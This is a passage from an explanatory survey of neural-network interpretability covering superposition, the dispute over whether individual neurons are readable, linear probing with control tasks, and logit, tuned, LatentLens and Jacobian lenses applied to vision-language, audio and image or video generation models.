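Shi and colleagues work through a small example with three features, which we can call dog, sofa and lamp, in two dimensions. Each feature has a direction of length one, at 120 degrees to the other two: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The hidden state is the sum of the directions of the features present. The readout for each feature is the dot product of the hidden state and that feature's direction, with ReLU setting negative values to zero.

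| Present | Hidden state | Readings for dog, sofa, lamp | After ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Dog and sofa | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Nothing | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only a dog is present, the other two features each read −0.5 instead of 0, an error called interference. ReLU sets these negative readings to zero, so all three features can be recovered exactly from two dimensions as long as they appear one at a time. When a dog and a sofa are both present, the correct two features read at half strength. When all three features are present, their directions cancel, and no method can distinguish the result from an empty picture.

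How well this works depends on how often features appear together. If each is present in 1% of pictures, independently of the others, then about 3% of pictures contain at least one. About one in a hundred of those contains two or more, and one picture in a million contains all three. The network can therefore represent a third feature while making errors on very few pictures.

Elhage and colleagues found that small networks can learn to represent more features than they have dimensions without being designed to. They trained a network to compress five features of differing importance into two numbers and reconstruct them with ReLU. When the features were usually all active, the network represented only the two most important ones, each on its own axis. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented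 all five, arranged as a pentagon. A space with many dimensions has room for far more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Superposition also makes it harder to tell whether a model has some piece of information. Shi and colleagues show this with two features that share a single number, one pushing it up and the other pushing it down. A readout with a ReLU recovers each feature almost perfectly when both are rare, explaining about 99% of the variance if each is present 1% of the time. The best linear readout never explains more than 50%, however rare the features are. A poor result from a linear method is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing.

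Researchers proposed superposition largely because many neurons in real networks respond to several apparently unrelated things. Such neurons are called polysemantic. In InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers published in 2014, one neuron responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model that Anthropic studied in 2023, one responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If a network represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must take part in representing several features.

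But polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. After the 45-degree rotation, the dog and the sofa each affected both numbers, even though there were no more features than dimensions. Shi and colleagues list three competing explanations for polysemantic neurons: rotated axes, redundancy left over from noisy training, and too few dimensions for the features. They report that nobody has measured how much each one contributes in a trained model.

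It can also be hard to say which things are unrelated. Goh, Cammarata and colleagues showed this for CLIP's image encoder in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). One neuron they found responds to photographs of spiders, to drawings of Spider-Man and to pictures of the written word "spider". As images these have almost nothing in common, yet most people would say that the neuron has one subject. (The encoder's ability to read had a cost. The team stuck a paper label saying "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified it as an iPod.)

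A neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things may really do so, or it may track a single property that the investigator doesn't know or that nobody has named yet. A commenter on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines a neuron that becomes more active when a system gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix. An investigator who had never heard of entropy would probably call it polysemantic. For much the same reason, Elhage and colleagues decided against defining features as things people understand. If AlphaFold, the protein-folding model, relies on a chemical structure that chemists haven't described, that structure should still count as a feature.

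### The dispute over superposition

For several years, most interpretability researchers took superposition to be the main reason neurons were hard to read. The toy models showed that superposition could happen, although Elhage and colleagues warned that it was "very unclear" what would generalize to real networks. The other main evidence came from the feature dictionaries of sparse autoencoders, as in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024). Earlier work had found neurons in InceptionV1 that detect curves at various angles, with some angles missing. A sparse autoencoder found additional curve detectors that filled gaps, and it also split some polysemantic neurons into parts that were easier to understand. This is roughly what one would expect if the layer detected more kinds of curve than it had neurons for.

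Sparse autoencoders provide weaker evidence of superposition than they appear to. The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, so having more features than dimensions isn't evidence in itself. Shi and colleagues also cite a 2026 result in which sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. A network without superposition could therefore also produce a large dictionary of readable features.

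Nick Cammarata, who worked on InceptionV1 with Chris Olah and helped produce the original evidence, changed position in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its main examples and that researchers can mostly study neurons directly.

Cammarata's best evidence is a retrained InceptionV1. In the original, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He kept the size and training data the same but added later design improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. In the retrained network, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons are easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser neurons but didn't pack unrelated things together. For example, a smaller network might have a single neuron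 for cars where a larger one has several for different kinds of car.

This seems to me-too explanations of the old last layer a serious blow.

If a shortage of neurons had caused the jumble, a network with the same number of neurons and the same data should have reproduced it, but it didn't. The coarser neurons are less of a problem for the theory, because the toy networks also dropped features they couldn't pack efficiently. A readable last layer in a new network doesn't explain the curve detectors found in the old one.

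Cammarata also retracts his interpretation of the circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition. In 2019 he and Olah found a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. They inferred that the network stored the car feature in a combination of neurons from which later layers could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network uses the combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the expected structure.

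Cammarata has rougher numbers for language models. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main function, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so had two related functions, and he and his colleagues didn't yet understand the other 2–4%. He thinks most of the apparent mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect related things step by step during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it had two unrelated functions.

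In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 90% from the 2026 audit. The OpenAI project studied GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and counted neurons whose automatically written explanations scored above a threshold, while the audit judged how many functions each pole had in a much newer model. Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing, for instance whether similar idioms in two languages do. I would treat it as a rough indication.

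The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports firmer measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each token passes through only a few of many small feed-forward networks ("experts"). Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Given a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would make the neuron fire, though this test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. A harder test switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. The paper acknowledges that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

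In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features for tracing circuits, which removes one practical reason for training a sparse autoencoder. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" in two unrelated settings, when the subject is John the Ripper (a program that cracks passwords) and when it is the Gospel writer, so it seems polysemantic only when judged by what makes it fire. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

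The most direct published reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), is sceptical. It measures how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The reply also questions how sparse Goodfire's model is. Tigges and colleagues had left untouched one expert that is active for every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, compared with the 7.8% implied by the original figure.

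These results concern how many neurons matter at once. Even if a model needs 286,000 neurons, each could still have one clear function. Testing the 90% figure requires people or models to label neurons independently, and inneratom-ai had announced such a study but not published it by the end of November 2026.

An older result also points the other way. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, with the principal components of its activations, the directions along which they vary most. Explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand. AlexNet predates the design improvements that Cammarata credits, so his account might cover this case too, but testing that would require retraining AlexNet.

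### What readable neurons would leave unexplained

Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, the hidden states that LLaVA passes from layer to layer would still be hard to read, because they aren't made of neurons. Each neuron in a feed-forward network adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active it is. LLaVA's language model has 11,008 neurons in each of 32 layers, or 352,256 in total, and all of them write into the same 4,096 dimensions, so their vectors can't all be perpendicular. The same is true of the output vectors, because the model scores 32,000 vocabulary entries using 4,096 numbers. This overlap shows that individual neurons can be easy to interpret even when the hidden states they write to combine many overlapping vectors. It isn't enough to establish superposition, which also requires that later layers or a decoder be able to recover the separate features.

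Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons. Having it everywhere would create too much interference, and correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. On this view, the toy models describe something real, but researchers applied them to the wrong part of the network.

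Even the residual stream may not fit the assumption, made by the toy models and many practical methods, that each direction stands for one concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is added. He also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one. These results show that the network's response to a vector can change completely with the vector's length, and that a label for its direction alone can be misleading. Because Hewitt trained these vectors deliberately, they don't show that models normally store concepts this way.

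Describing what each neuron does also doesn't explain attention. When LLaVA answers a question about a dog on a sofa, attention heads carry information from the image positions to the text positions, and a list of neuron functions doesn't show which head moved what. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes feed-forward networks as already fairly tractable but expects researchers to need other tools for the residual stream and for attention.

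The length of the explanation is another obstacle. The largest Gemma 3 model turns a picture into 256 visual tokens. If each of these needed as many neurons as a text token does, explaining one picture would involve about 73 million neuron activations. Giving each one a readable label would make them much easier to look up, but someone would still have to find the few that determined the answer and work out how they interact.

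Readable neurons can be useful well before that. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons by their descriptions and effects and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

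These language-model results all come from text. The evidence on images comes mainly from image classifiers and CLIP, which don't generate images. In a diffusion transformer, the same neuron processes nearly pure noise at one step and an almost finished image at another, and it is still an open question whether such neurons are as readable.

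## Probing for a chosen concept

A researcher chooses a concept and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict it from hidden states. This makes it fairly easy to check whether the photograph can be identified as showing a dog from all 4,096 numbers together, even though no one can tell what the 2,000th number over the dog's ear means. The missing axis labels are much less of a problem here, because if someone rotated all the hidden states, a probe trained on them would just learn rotated weights.

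### How to train a probe

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a property with a definite answer for every input, such as whether a photograph shows a dog.
2. Collect and label photographs with and without dogs, in similar surroundings.
3. Choose a layer and a token position. Many studies average the hidden states over all image positions. Others use the last text position, where the model produces its answer.
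4. Run the photographs through the model without changing its weights, record the hidden states and train the probe on them.
5. Test the probe on photographs that it has not seen.
6. Compare its accuracy with that of control probes.

Researchers often repeat the probing at many places in the model. *VocalGrad* (2026), for example, probes speech models before the language model, at its last layer and at the position that produces the answer, to find where information about a sound stops being readable.

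For a yes-or-no property, the usual probe is

p(dog | h) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, b is one more learned number, and the function σ turns any number into a probability. For LLaVA, the probe has 4,097 learned numbers. With several classes, the probe has a set of weights for each class and uses softmax instead of σ. For a quantity such as depth, the probe predicts w · h + b directly.

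The probe is this simple on purpose. A large network can learn to recognize dogs from raw pixels, and a large probe trained on hidden states could likewise work out the concept itself. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers, so if it succeeds, the model has already put the information in a form that such a sum can read. However, it can miss information in other forms, as with the two features sharing one number, where no linear readout explained more than half the variance.

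### What the controls rule out

Even a linear probe can memorize the labels it is trained on. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech. In the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used that label wherever the word occurred. A probe can predict these labels only by memorizing them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

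The linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had the higher selectivity, 31.4 points. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still recommends measuring selectivity.

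Suppose a probe on LLaVA's hidden states predicts whether the main object in a photograph usually belongs indoors, and it is right 92% of the time. For the control, a coin flip assigns each kind of object to group A or group B, so all sofas might be in A and all dogs in B. A second probe learns to predict these groups and is right 85% of the time. The selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies, 7 points. The hidden states distinguish sofas from dogs, but the first probe may have memorized which kinds of object belong indoors. Testing it on kinds of object missing from the training set would help settle this.

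Many multimodal studies use a weaker control that shuffles the labels separately for each input. A probe can't learn anything from these labels that applies to new inputs, so it should score close to chance even if it is good at memorizing. Shuffling does show how high a probe can score by luck. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) retrains each of its probes 1,000 times on shuffled answers for this purpose, and *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) includes a shuffled control at each of 49 points in Gemma-4 12B.

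Selectivity has a weakness too, because control accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probed model had random weights. Low selectivity may therefore partly mean that the model distinguishes words or objects very well.

### Depth and physics in image and video generators

Stable Diffusion learned from images without depth data. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, tested whether it still represents which parts of a scene are near and which are far. They generated 1,000 images in 15 denoising steps each and discarded the unsuitable ones. Generated scenes have no true depth, so they used one existing network to estimate depth from the finished images and another to outline the main object. They then trained linear probes on 246 images to predict these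 labels from the self-attention layers, and tested them on 371 others.

At the last step, the predicted outlines had an average Dice score of 0.85, where 1 means perfect overlap. The best score on a copy of the network with random weights was 0.30. The depth error was 0.47, compared with 0.95 for the random copy. Performance rose quickly and levelled off after step 5, when the picture still looks like noise to a person.

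When Chen and colleagues ran the depth network on the unfinished pictures, it failed until step 11. The network had learned from natural images, so it might fail on noisy ones even if they contained the layout. Its failure therefore doesn't establish that the hidden states contain the layout before the picture does.

The same problem affects a stronger claim about video. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran video generators backwards on test videos of physically possible and impossible events, going from each video's compressed code to noise, and recorded the hidden states along the way. Linear probes on the hidden states of WAN-1.3B classified videos as possible or impossible with 81.27% accuracy on average, while probes on the compressed code scored 50%, the same as guessing. Esmati and colleagues concluded that the generator itself builds the physical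 signal, and that such models "know more than they show".

Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, set out to find the same thing in models that generate human movement and ended up disputing it. At every step, a diffusion model's output implies an estimate of the finished result. The model computes this estimate from its hidden states and the noisy input (and in some designs the text), so if a probe reads more from the hidden states than from the estimate, the information may only be easier to extract there. A fair test has to tune both readouts equally well and then measure

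gain = R²(estimate + layer) − R²(estimate)

where R² is the share of the variation that a readout explains. For balance, adding a layer gained at most 0.01, and the equivalent test for whether the body was in the air gave the same result. The one clear exception was how fast jumping bodies fall, where the layers of one model added about 0.08 early in denoising. That gain faded as the estimate caught up. A pilot with only 256 motions had pointed the other way, because too little training data can reverse the comparison.

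Ghorbani also measured how much each small region of the video code changes between frames, using a fixed calculation, and applied a linear probe to the result. This method picked the impossible video out of a pair 78% of the time. Choosing between two videos is easier than judging one alone, so this figure isn't comparable with the 81.27%. But it shows that the code contains information about plausibility that the earlier linear probes did not detect. A probe can still read plausibility from the generator's hidden states, but this result greatly weakens the claim that the generator created that information.

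### What vision-language models encode but fail to use

When a vision-language model gives a wrong answer, probes can help locate the problem. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, used existing models that attach different frozen image encoders to the same language model, with connectors trained on LLaVA-1.5's data. The team compared the models' answers with answers read directly from the encoders. In the matching tasks, for instance, one picture has a marked point and another has four candidates, and the direct readout picks the candidate whose patch vector is most similar. Only the depth task needed a trained readout, which was more complex than a linear probe. These are the results for CLIP:

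| Task | Read directly from CLIP | Full model | Full model, blank picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match a point under new lighting or viewpoint | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Match the same part of two objects | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% |
| Match parts with the same function | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% |
| Say which object is nearer | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
| Match art styles | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% |
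| Find the odd object out | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% |

In most of these tasks, the model did about as well with a blank picture as with the real one. Direct readouts mostly kept working in the connector and the language model's layers, so the information was still present there. On most tasks, fine-tuning the language model helped more than fine-tuning the encoder or the connector.

*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) examined the keys and values that attention stores for image positions, from which later text positions get their visual information. In LLaVA-OneVision 7B, the values became more useful for outlining objects up to layers 14–15, then much less useful. On 234 two-option questions about art style, comparing the stored values gave the right answer 81.1% of the time, while the model answered 53.8% correctly. Only the values gave the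 right answer on a third of the questions, and only the model did on 6.0%.

The gap is larger still for dog breeds. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes at three stages of several models and compared them with the written answers. With 15 breeds to choose from, the probes on LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 91.9% at the encoder, 88.7% at the connector and 25.9% at the language model's output, while the written answers scored 19.9%. By the output stage, even a probe could no longer read most of the breed information. The comparison favours the probes a little, since they were trained on 1,500 labelled dog images, while only 0.17% of LLaVA's fine-tuning data concerned dog breeds.

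The order reversed for judgments of whether one object was above, below, left or right of another, where the encoder probes scored 50.2% and the written answers 63.0%. Chandhok and colleagues blame the encoder's training data. Their probes also averaged the vectors over the whole image, which may have discarded some of the layout that the language model could still use. Other work also finds that the language model can improve on the encoder. In *Blinded by Language*, multimodal models did 10–15% worse than their own vision encoders at recognizing objects but better at counting and relations. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) found that the language model could largely make up for visual vectors that carried less context.

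Counting shows in more detail how such errors arise. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) gave four vision-language models pictures of one to nine objects and probed the last text position. One probe predicted the true count and another predicted the count that the model would give. Most types of probe scored above 80%, and on Qwen3-VL-8B they were nearly perfect. The true count became readable in earlier layers than the model's answer. However, a probe that had to express the count as one weighted sum did badly, especially in later layers, while a linear probe with separate weights for each count did about as well as a small network. The researchers also trained detectors to predict when the model would be wrong, and asking the model again only when a detector predicted an error raised accuracy by up to 15.6 points.

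Models that process audio show similar gaps. *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) studied Gemma-4 12B and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. A probe on the last layer identified which word a speaker had drawn out with 96.2% accuracy, while the answers were right only 37.1% of the time, with chance at 25%. The probe had an advantage because the researchers gave it the start and end of each segment. *Direct or Mediated?* (2026) found that probes could identify spoken commands, musical genres and kinds of sound with best accuracies of roughly 78–87%, and that the information was still present when the models answered wrongly.

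These gaps don't show how much of the information a model uses when it answers correctly. Chen's and El-Shangiti's teams both later tested this by changing the hidden states.

Sometimes the encoder seems to be the weak point. *Forgotten Polygons* (Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues, 2025) found that all the language models tested answered correctly when asked in text how many sides a heptagon has, but most of the multimodal versions almost never recognized a picture of one. In LLaVA-OneVision's encoder, 99.1% of a triangle's 20 nearest neighbours were other triangles, while only 41.1% of a heptagon's were heptagons, and most of the rest were hexagons and octagons. With six shapes, random neighbours would match about 17% of the time, so the encoder does capture something about heptagons. The pictures also varied in colour, size and rotation, which affect the distances between vectors. A trained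 probe could learn to ignore these differences, and might separate the shapes better than the nearest-neighbour results suggest.

In unified models, the generating side may represent details that the understanding side misses. Ru, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *What Generation Knows*, compared the two sides in six models, using 2,084 pairs of pictures that differed in one object, attribute, count or spatial relation. They measured how much each side's vectors differed between the two pictures, relative to the difference produced by a meaningless change of the same size in the same region. The generating side was more sensitive to all four kinds of change in all six models. This is a measure of similarity, so it doesn't show that a probe could tell what had changed. But models trained to draw on the generating side scored 3.56 to 5.98 points higher on average in image understanding than models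 fine-tuned on the same data without it.

### Where probes go wrong

In a multimodal model, a probe can detect a concept from the text rather than the picture. The question "What breed is this dog?" mentions a dog, so a probe at the last text position could detect "dog" without using the image. In an image generator, the prompt "a lighthouse in fog" reaches every image position through cross-attention. One way to test how much the text reveals is to leave out the picture. When Chandhok and colleagues gave the breed questions to a language model without pictures, it scored 11.6%, against 6.6% for guessing, so the wording explained very little. For generators, one can compare outputs made from the same prompt, since the prompt can't explain any difference between them.

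The order of the input also matters, because attention can carry text that comes before an image into the hidden states over the image. Liu and colleagues found that placing a correct description of the scene before pictures of highways at night raised the score for labelling image regions from 63.4 to 68.2, while a wrong description lowered it to 62.1. A probe on those image positions would therefore read a mixture of picture and text.

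Incidental properties of a sound clip, such as its length, can also reveal the label a probe is trained to predict. To control for this, *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) uses linear regression to remove clip length and 18 acoustic features from the hidden states, then trains its tone-of-voice probes on what is left.

A probe can also pass a test on held-out data and fail elsewhere, because the held-out photographs usually share the quirks of the training set. Chandhok and colleagues replaced objects with silhouettes to measure how much the background contributed. Accuracy for LLaVA-1.5's encoder fell from 76.9% to 60.0% with silhouettes on the original background and to 44.3% with silhouettes on a white one, so the background alone added about 16 points. More encouragingly, *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) found that probes for quantities such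 as speed, momentum and gravity in three video generators still worked when the background, the viewpoint, or the shape and number of objects changed.

A concept may be present in a representation even when a probe fails to find it. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* gives this caveat about its own results because its probes used averaged vectors. A probe might succeed with a larger training set, a different position or a nonlinear readout.

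The last limitation is that a probe can detect only concepts someone has chosen to test for, and better controls can't fix this. A probe trained on 15 dog breeds will assign one of them to a photograph of a cat. It also won't reveal that the model identified the breed from a watermark, unless someone suspects this and labels the watermarks. Each new concept needs its own labelled examples, so people can't train a probe for a concept they don't have themselves.

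## Translating hidden states into words and pictures

A lens takes a single hidden state, such as the one over the dog's ear, and returns words or a picture. Unlike a probe, it doesn't need a concept chosen in advance, and most lenses don't need labelled examples either. They do need something to compare the hidden state with, and the results depend heavily on that choice. With one lens, most visual tokens in a vision-language model look meaningless, while another returns sensible words for most of the same tokens.

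### Single words from the vocabulary

Krojer and colleagues point out that several lenses follow the same procedure. Each has a list of candidate descriptions, and each description has a reference vector rⱼ. For a hidden state h, the lens

1. computes a score sⱼ = f(h, rⱼ) for every candidate, where f measures similarity,
2. picks the few candidates with the highest scores, and
3. returns their descriptions.

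The embedding lens compares a hidden state with the input embedding of each token in the model's vocabulary, using cosine similarity as the score. It is natural to try this on visual tokens because the connector feeds them into the language model in the same place as word embeddings.

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, uses the other end of the model. It multiplies a hidden state from any layer by the unembedding matrix W_U, which the model itself applies only to the last layer:

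logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Here norm is the model's final normalization step. The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. In LLaVA, one reading takes about 131 million multiplications (4,096 × 32,000), roughly 2% of what the whole language model needs for one token.

*J-Space* (2026), an introductory article, applies the logit lens to Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". To continue with "eight legs", the model needs the concept of a spider, which the prompt doesn't name. The article shows readings at the end of the prompt from layer 15 onward. In the lower of these layers, they include "been", "not" and "a", which could follow "has" in almost any sentence. "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

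The early readings are poor partly because the logit lens assumes that every layer represents words with the same directions as the last layer. This is roughly true near the end of a model and less true in earlier layers. The tuned lens tries to correct for this by learning a linear map and an offset for each layer, trained so that each reading matches the model's final prediction. This training can make the lens show the final answer in place of an intermediate step. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found this problem with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. On a prompt that leads to the answer "red" by way of Mars, the tuned lens gave "red" instead of "Mars" from 38% of the way through the model onwards.

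There is even less reason to expect a good reading from visual tokens, since training usually doesn't require the model to predict anything at the image positions. When Krojer and colleagues applied the logit lens to a picture of written text, it returned "es" and "potato" over the word "couch". These are reasonable continuations of the word, but they don't describe the picture.

### Words in context

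Krojer and colleagues designed LatentLens to avoid both the fixed reference vectors and the restriction to vocabulary entries, many of which are only pieces of words. Its candidates are words in the middle of a phrase. For the phrases, the researchers used their three million stored captions, which come from Visual Genome, a collection of annotated photographs. One is "the door of a pickup truck". The index keeps at most 20 hidden states for each vocabulary entry per layer. To read a visual token at position i and layer m, LatentLens computes

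s = cos(hᵢ(m), rⱼ,ₜ(l))

for every stored state r, where t is a word's position in description j and l is the layer it came from. The two layers, m and l, don't have to be the same. The lens returns the five closest words together with the phrases they came from. For a patch showing a church tower, one of these was "clocks" in "large tower with clocks".

Building the index took about 13 hours, most of it not spent on the GPU. Each language model needs its own index, which only has to be built once. Reading all the patches of a photograph then takes about 29 milliseconds. A random 1% of the index works nearly as well and needs only 250 megabytes.

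The researchers tested the lenses on 15 vision-language models. For nine of these, they paired each of three language models with each of three image encoders and trained only the connector. The other six were finished models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B. For each sampled patch, GPT-5 was given the photograph with a red box around the patch and the five words from one lens. It counted the visual token as interpretable if at least one word fitted. Averaged over all models and layers, 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with the embedding lens and 24% with the logit lens.

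GPT-5's judgments matched those of human annotators (the researchers themselves) in 84.4% of 1,020 cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.68. This is good enough for comparing lenses, but the test was lenient. A word could pass by naming something elsewhere in the photograph, or by being loosely associated with it, so "holiday" might pass for a patch of sky above a beach. LatentLens also has an advantage because all its candidates come from descriptions of photographs, so a random candidate is more likely to fit a photograph than a random vocabulary entry, which might be a piece of computer code.

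One of the team's own control experiments suggests that this matters. They trained a connector for a different task, in which the model only had to say whether an object was at the top or bottom of the picture. Its visual tokens shared almost none of their closest words with the captioning model's, yet about 38% of them still counted as interpretable, compared with 72% for the captioning model. Some of those readings may have been correct, but 68% is probably too high an estimate of the share of visual tokens with an accurate label.

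The same experiment shows that training on captions makes visual tokens much more readable. This training seems to matter more than the encoder's own, because visual tokens from DINOv2, which never learned from text, were also mostly interpretable. However, when the team repeated the training with a different random seed, only about half of the five words closest to each visual token stayed the same.

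Results for the finished models varied widely. LatentLens made 86% of visual tokens interpretable in Molmo-7B-D, 55–62% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, and only 33–35% in two larger models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues trace the worst drops to "hub neighbours", a few stored states that are the closest match for most visual tokens whatever the photograph shows. They removed the hubs by rescaling each dimension of the visual and text states separately, using each group's average and spread. In the three models they corrected, interpretability then stayed at roughly 50–80% in all layers. Hubs are particularly misleading because the words they return can look sensible. Users of such a lens can check for them by seeing whether unrelated photographs return the same words.

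LatentLens also found that visual tokens entering the language model tend to most resemble text hidden states from the middle layers, rather than those from the input. For OLMo-7B with SigLIP, most matches for visual tokens at the input came from layer 8, and for Qwen2-7B with SigLIP the best-matching layer was always 16. This makes sense because, by those layers, a word's hidden state reflects its context, as a visual token does from the start. It also helps explain why the embedding lens does badly, since it compares visual tokens with words that have no context yet.

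Krojer and colleagues found no sign that a few extreme dimensions caused the pattern. Hubs might still affect it in some models, because each hub comes from one particular layer. The team hasn't tested whether the content LatentLens finds influences the model's answers.

### Words the model could produce later

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, starts from the effect of a hidden state on the model's output. Suppose someone changes one number in a hidden state by a tiny amount. The numbers in the final layer will change slightly too, both at that position and at later ones. A Jacobian is the table of all these effects, with one row for each number in the final state and one column for each number in the earlier state. Gurnee and colleagues compute it for many texts and take the average:

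J(l) = E [ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h(l),t ]

The average runs over texts, over positions t and over all positions t′ from t onwards. To read a hidden state, the lens applies this table first and then proceeds like the logit lens:

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J(l) h))

If J(l) left the hidden state unchanged, this would be the logit lens. The averaging makes the method different from predicting the next word. A direction may raise the probability of "spider" in one text because of a peculiarity of the sentence, but a direction that raises it on average, across unrelated texts and at any later position, is more likely to represent the concept in general.

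For a model as wide as LLaVA, J(l) would have about 16.8 million entries per layer. Computing it takes, for each text, one backward pass (the calculation that produces gradients in training) per output dimension, although many passes can run in parallel. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 texts of 128 tokens. In their tests on Sonnet 4.5, as few as 10 texts were enough to do better than the logit lens and the tuned lens.

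In the example from *J-Space*, the spider shows up at an earlier layer with the Jacobian lens. "Spiders" appears at layer 21 and is the top reading at layers 22 to 24. At layer 25 the readings shift to body parts such as "legs" and "claws". One would expect a model to use the concepts in this order, although someone who already knows the answer will easily recognize such a sequence.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore also changed the hidden states. They swapped the part of each state along the "spider" direction for the corresponding part along "ant", and Sonnet 4.5 answered that the animal had 6 legs instead of 8. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

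One of the paper's examples applies the lens to a face drawn with keyboard characters, which the model receives as text. At the "^" that forms the nose, the lens returns "nose" in the middle layers, although the word isn't in the prompt. This shows that the model can recognize a shape from text characters, but it doesn't show that the lens can read the 576 visual tokens of a photograph, which reach the language model by a different route.

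#### How much of a hidden state the words cover

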